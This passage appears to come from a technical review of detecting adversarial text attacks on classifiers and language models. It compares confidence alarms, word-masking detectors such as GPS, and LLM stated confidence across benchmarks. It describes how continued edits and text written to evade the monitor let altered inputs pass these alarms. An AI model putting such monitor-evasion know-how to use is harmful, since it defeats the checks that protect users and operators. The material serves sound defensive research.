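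When TextFooler kept editing SST reviews after the label flipped, the share of altered reviews that the alarm caught halved, but the AUROC fell only from 0.880 to 0.819. Most ordinary reviews probably score well above 0.9, so an altered review at 0.92 still ranks below them. The alarm misses that review because its threshold is set to flag the least confident tenth of ordinary reviews, and 0.92 is above that threshold.

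An altered text loses little meaning when the attacker keeps editing it. Human judges rated how well the altered texts kept their meaning on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average across three attacks fell from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp. The trade-off looked worse for attackers on images. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) found that an altered image had to lose quality before the classifier's probabilities looked like those for an ordinary image.

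More elaborate detectors had the same weakness. One models where the features of ordinary texts usually lie and flags texts whose features fall elsewhere. It mostly caught altered texts close to the decision boundary and did worse than confidence alone in most tests with ordinary attacks. On SST reviews altered by the longer TextFooler attack, its F1 score was 0.45.

The longer attacks badly weakened the existing detectors but did not reduce them to chance. Yin and colleagues call the result worse than random guessing because they compare it with a detector that flags half of all texts at random, which scores 0.5. A detector that flags 10% of texts at random would score about 0.17.

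Some of the altered texts that a detector misses may be classified correctly, because the edit changed their meaning. Yin and colleagues had people relabel the SST reviews that BAE had altered. People judged that the edit had reversed the sentiment in 59.7% of the reviews that the team's own detector missed, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. In one example, BAE had replaced "bright" with "bad". The classifier was right to change its label there, so there was no reason for its confidence to be low.

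### Large models and inserted text

The tests on BERT date from 2022. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five newer systems on AG News with an attack that inserts text into the article instead of swapping words. The systems were gpt-6-luna, a commercial classification service; Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, two general language models; open-bosun, an open model designed for classification decisions; and a smaller classifier built from a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

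Low confidence distinguished answers that the attack had changed from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on every system except open-bosun, where it was 0.55. Yao and colleagues then used 100 other articles, all unaltered, to set a threshold for at most 5% false alarms. The table shows results for the three systems they accessed over the internet. The AUROC column covers five kinds of inserted text, and the other columns cover one simple kind.

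| System | AUROC of low confidence | Articles whose label the attack changed | Changed labels that the alarm missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 0.90 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.87 | 27% | 51% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.86 | 21% | 70% |

These systems were nearly certain about most ordinary articles, so a changed answer stood out even if its confidence was fairly high. But the threshold depends on the few ordinary articles the system was least confident about, and it lay between 0.62 and 0.70. In one case, gpt-6-luna labelled a sports article as sports with a probability of 1.00, then as world news with 0.80 after the insertion. That is above the threshold, so the altered article would have passed.

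The missed shares are rough estimates. With 100 articles, the fifth-lowest confidence alone sets the threshold, so a different set of articles could change it considerably. Yao and colleagues accounted for this by resampling the articles, and the plausible range for the missed share ran from 21% to 100% across the three systems. Three similar runs gave comparable results, with between 42% and 76% of changed labels missed. When text was written to evade the monitor, nearly every changed label on these systems got past the alarm.

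Replacing confidence with the entropy or the gap between the top two probabilities changed the AUROC by at most 0.02 on every system. The task mattered more. Low confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00 on four easily separated categories of encyclopedia entries, which the systems classified with 96.5% to 100% accuracy. On four easily confused categories of questions, where accuracy was 71.0% to 77.5%, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.75. The systems were probably already unsure about many unaltered questions, so an altered one did not stand out.

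### Detectors that change the text again

If an attacker can raise the classifier's confidence on an altered text, a detector needs some other sign of alteration. It could change the text again and measure how the classifier responds. If the classification of an altered text depends on a few badly chosen words, hiding words should change the classifier's output more than it would for an ordinary text.

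Yin and colleagues built their own detector partly on this idea. It makes 100 copies of a text, hides 10% to 40% of the words in each at random, and averages how much probability the original prediction loses:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - p_y(x_i)\bigr)$$

$y$ is the label predicted for the full text, and $p_y(x_i)$ is its probability on the $i$-th copy. The detector also runs the full text through the classifier ten times with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the probabilities vary. It compares both numbers with those of ordinary texts and combines them.

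The detector was hardly better than confidence on SST when attacks stopped at the first label flip. It caught 67.1% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, compared with 64.0% for confidence, and 45.9% of those altered by BAE, compared with 45.1%. When the attacks continued to a probability of 0.9, the detector caught 62.0% of the TextFooler reviews, twice as many as confidence did, and 51.4% of the BAE reviews, four times as many.

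Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look at the classifier's internal features instead of its probabilities. Their detector works as follows.

1. It estimates how important each word is from the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's vector.
2. It hides the 20 most important words one at a time and measures how far the vector for the whole text moves each time.
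3. It passes the importance and the movement for each word, in the order of the text, to a small network trained to tell altered texts from ordinary ones.

The measure of movement is the same kind of distance that Raina and Gales used between sentence vectors. In an example that Tuck and Verma (2025) give in a longer version of the same paper, an attack changes "awful" to "terrible" in a short film review. Hiding "terrible" in the altered review moves the vector by 0.028, compared with 0.014 for hiding "awful" in the original.

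Those are also the averages over all their experiments, which covered three datasets (IMDB, AG News and Yelp), two classifiers (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and three attacks. On average, the vectors of altered texts moved 1.89 times as far as those of ordinary texts. Tuck and Verma write that the altered words are unusually sensitive, but hiding randomly chosen words gave almost the same ratio, 1.88. The averages therefore suggest that altered texts are less stable as a whole, and they don't show that the words the attacker changed are especially sensitive.

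Choosing the right words to hide still made the detector more accurate. The table compares its accuracy, averaged over the three datasets and two classifiers, with that of a version that hides random words and two earlier detectors. Of the earlier detectors, TextShield combines several gradient measures, and the sharpness detector measures how steeply the loss can rise near a text.

| Attack | GPS | GPS with random words | TextShield | Sharpness detector |
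|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83.2% | 71.0% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| TextFooler | 89.4% | 78.3% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 92.9% | 83.4% | 85.4% | 84.9% |

The reported accuracy of above 85% holds for the overall average of 88.5%, but not for five of the 18 combinations. All five used BERT-Attack, and the lowest accuracy was 75.5%.

They did not compare GPS with plain confidence, but figures from Yin and colleagues allow a rough comparison if we assume that half of the texts are altered. Against TextFooler on AG News, a confidence-based alarm that catches 95.2% of altered texts with 10% false alarms is right 92.6% of the time. GPS was right 88.7% of the time for RoBERTa and 88.4% for DeBERTa. On Yelp, confidence is right 82.0% of the time by the same calculation, compared with 89.9% and 91.7% for GPS. The classifiers differ, so small gaps mean little, but GPS does not clearly beat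 confidence on AG News, even though the classifier already provides confidence.

GPS also takes more work to set up, because it needs access to the classifier's internals and a training set of texts that an attack has already altered. It can run with little compute, since hiding only five words gave 98% of the performance of hiding 50. A detector trained on one dataset worked almost as well on another, with an F1 of 0.878 on IMDB after training on Yelp. Detectors transferred less reliably between attacks. After training on TextFooler, the detector scored 0.915 on DeepWordBug and 0.839 on BERT-Attack. After training only on DeepWordBug's misspellings, it scored 0.649 on BERT-Attack, which is lower than the 0.667 that flagging everything would score if half of the test texts were altered.

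The attacks in these tests stop as soon as the label flips, so the results do not show how well GPS performs on texts pushed further past the decision boundary. The detector from Yin and colleagues, which also relies on hiding words, mostly still worked on such texts, which is encouraging. An attacker who knows about the check is a harder test. In the 2026 image study of stability under mild changes, such an attacker defeated a similar check, although most of the attacks then failed to change the label.

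### Confidence that a language model states in words

When a service returns only written answers, the remaining signal is the confidence the model states when asked. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) measures how stable this stated confidence is under small edits to a question. The table averages results for Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 over three sets of questions, including medical ones, and four ways of asking for the confidence.

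| Edits to the question | Average fall in stated confidence | Questions on which it fell | Correct answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms only | 5.8 points | 29.3% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Synonyms, reordered words and deletions | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |

Synonyms lowered the stated confidence on about three questions in ten. On those questions it fell by 18.5 points on average, which a monitor might notice. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step about medical questions, the broader edits changed 24.0% of its correct answers, but its average stated confidence fell only from 96.6% to 94.8%.

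These averages cover every question, including those with unchanged answers, so they do not measure how confident the models were in the changed answers. The edits also aimed to lower the stated confidence. An attacker who only wants a different answer has no reason to lower it, and could keep editing until the model states high confidence in the wrong answer, as Formento and colleagues found with a film review. Both models are old by 2026 standards. Obadinma and Zhu also tried several common defences and found most ineffective or counterproductive.
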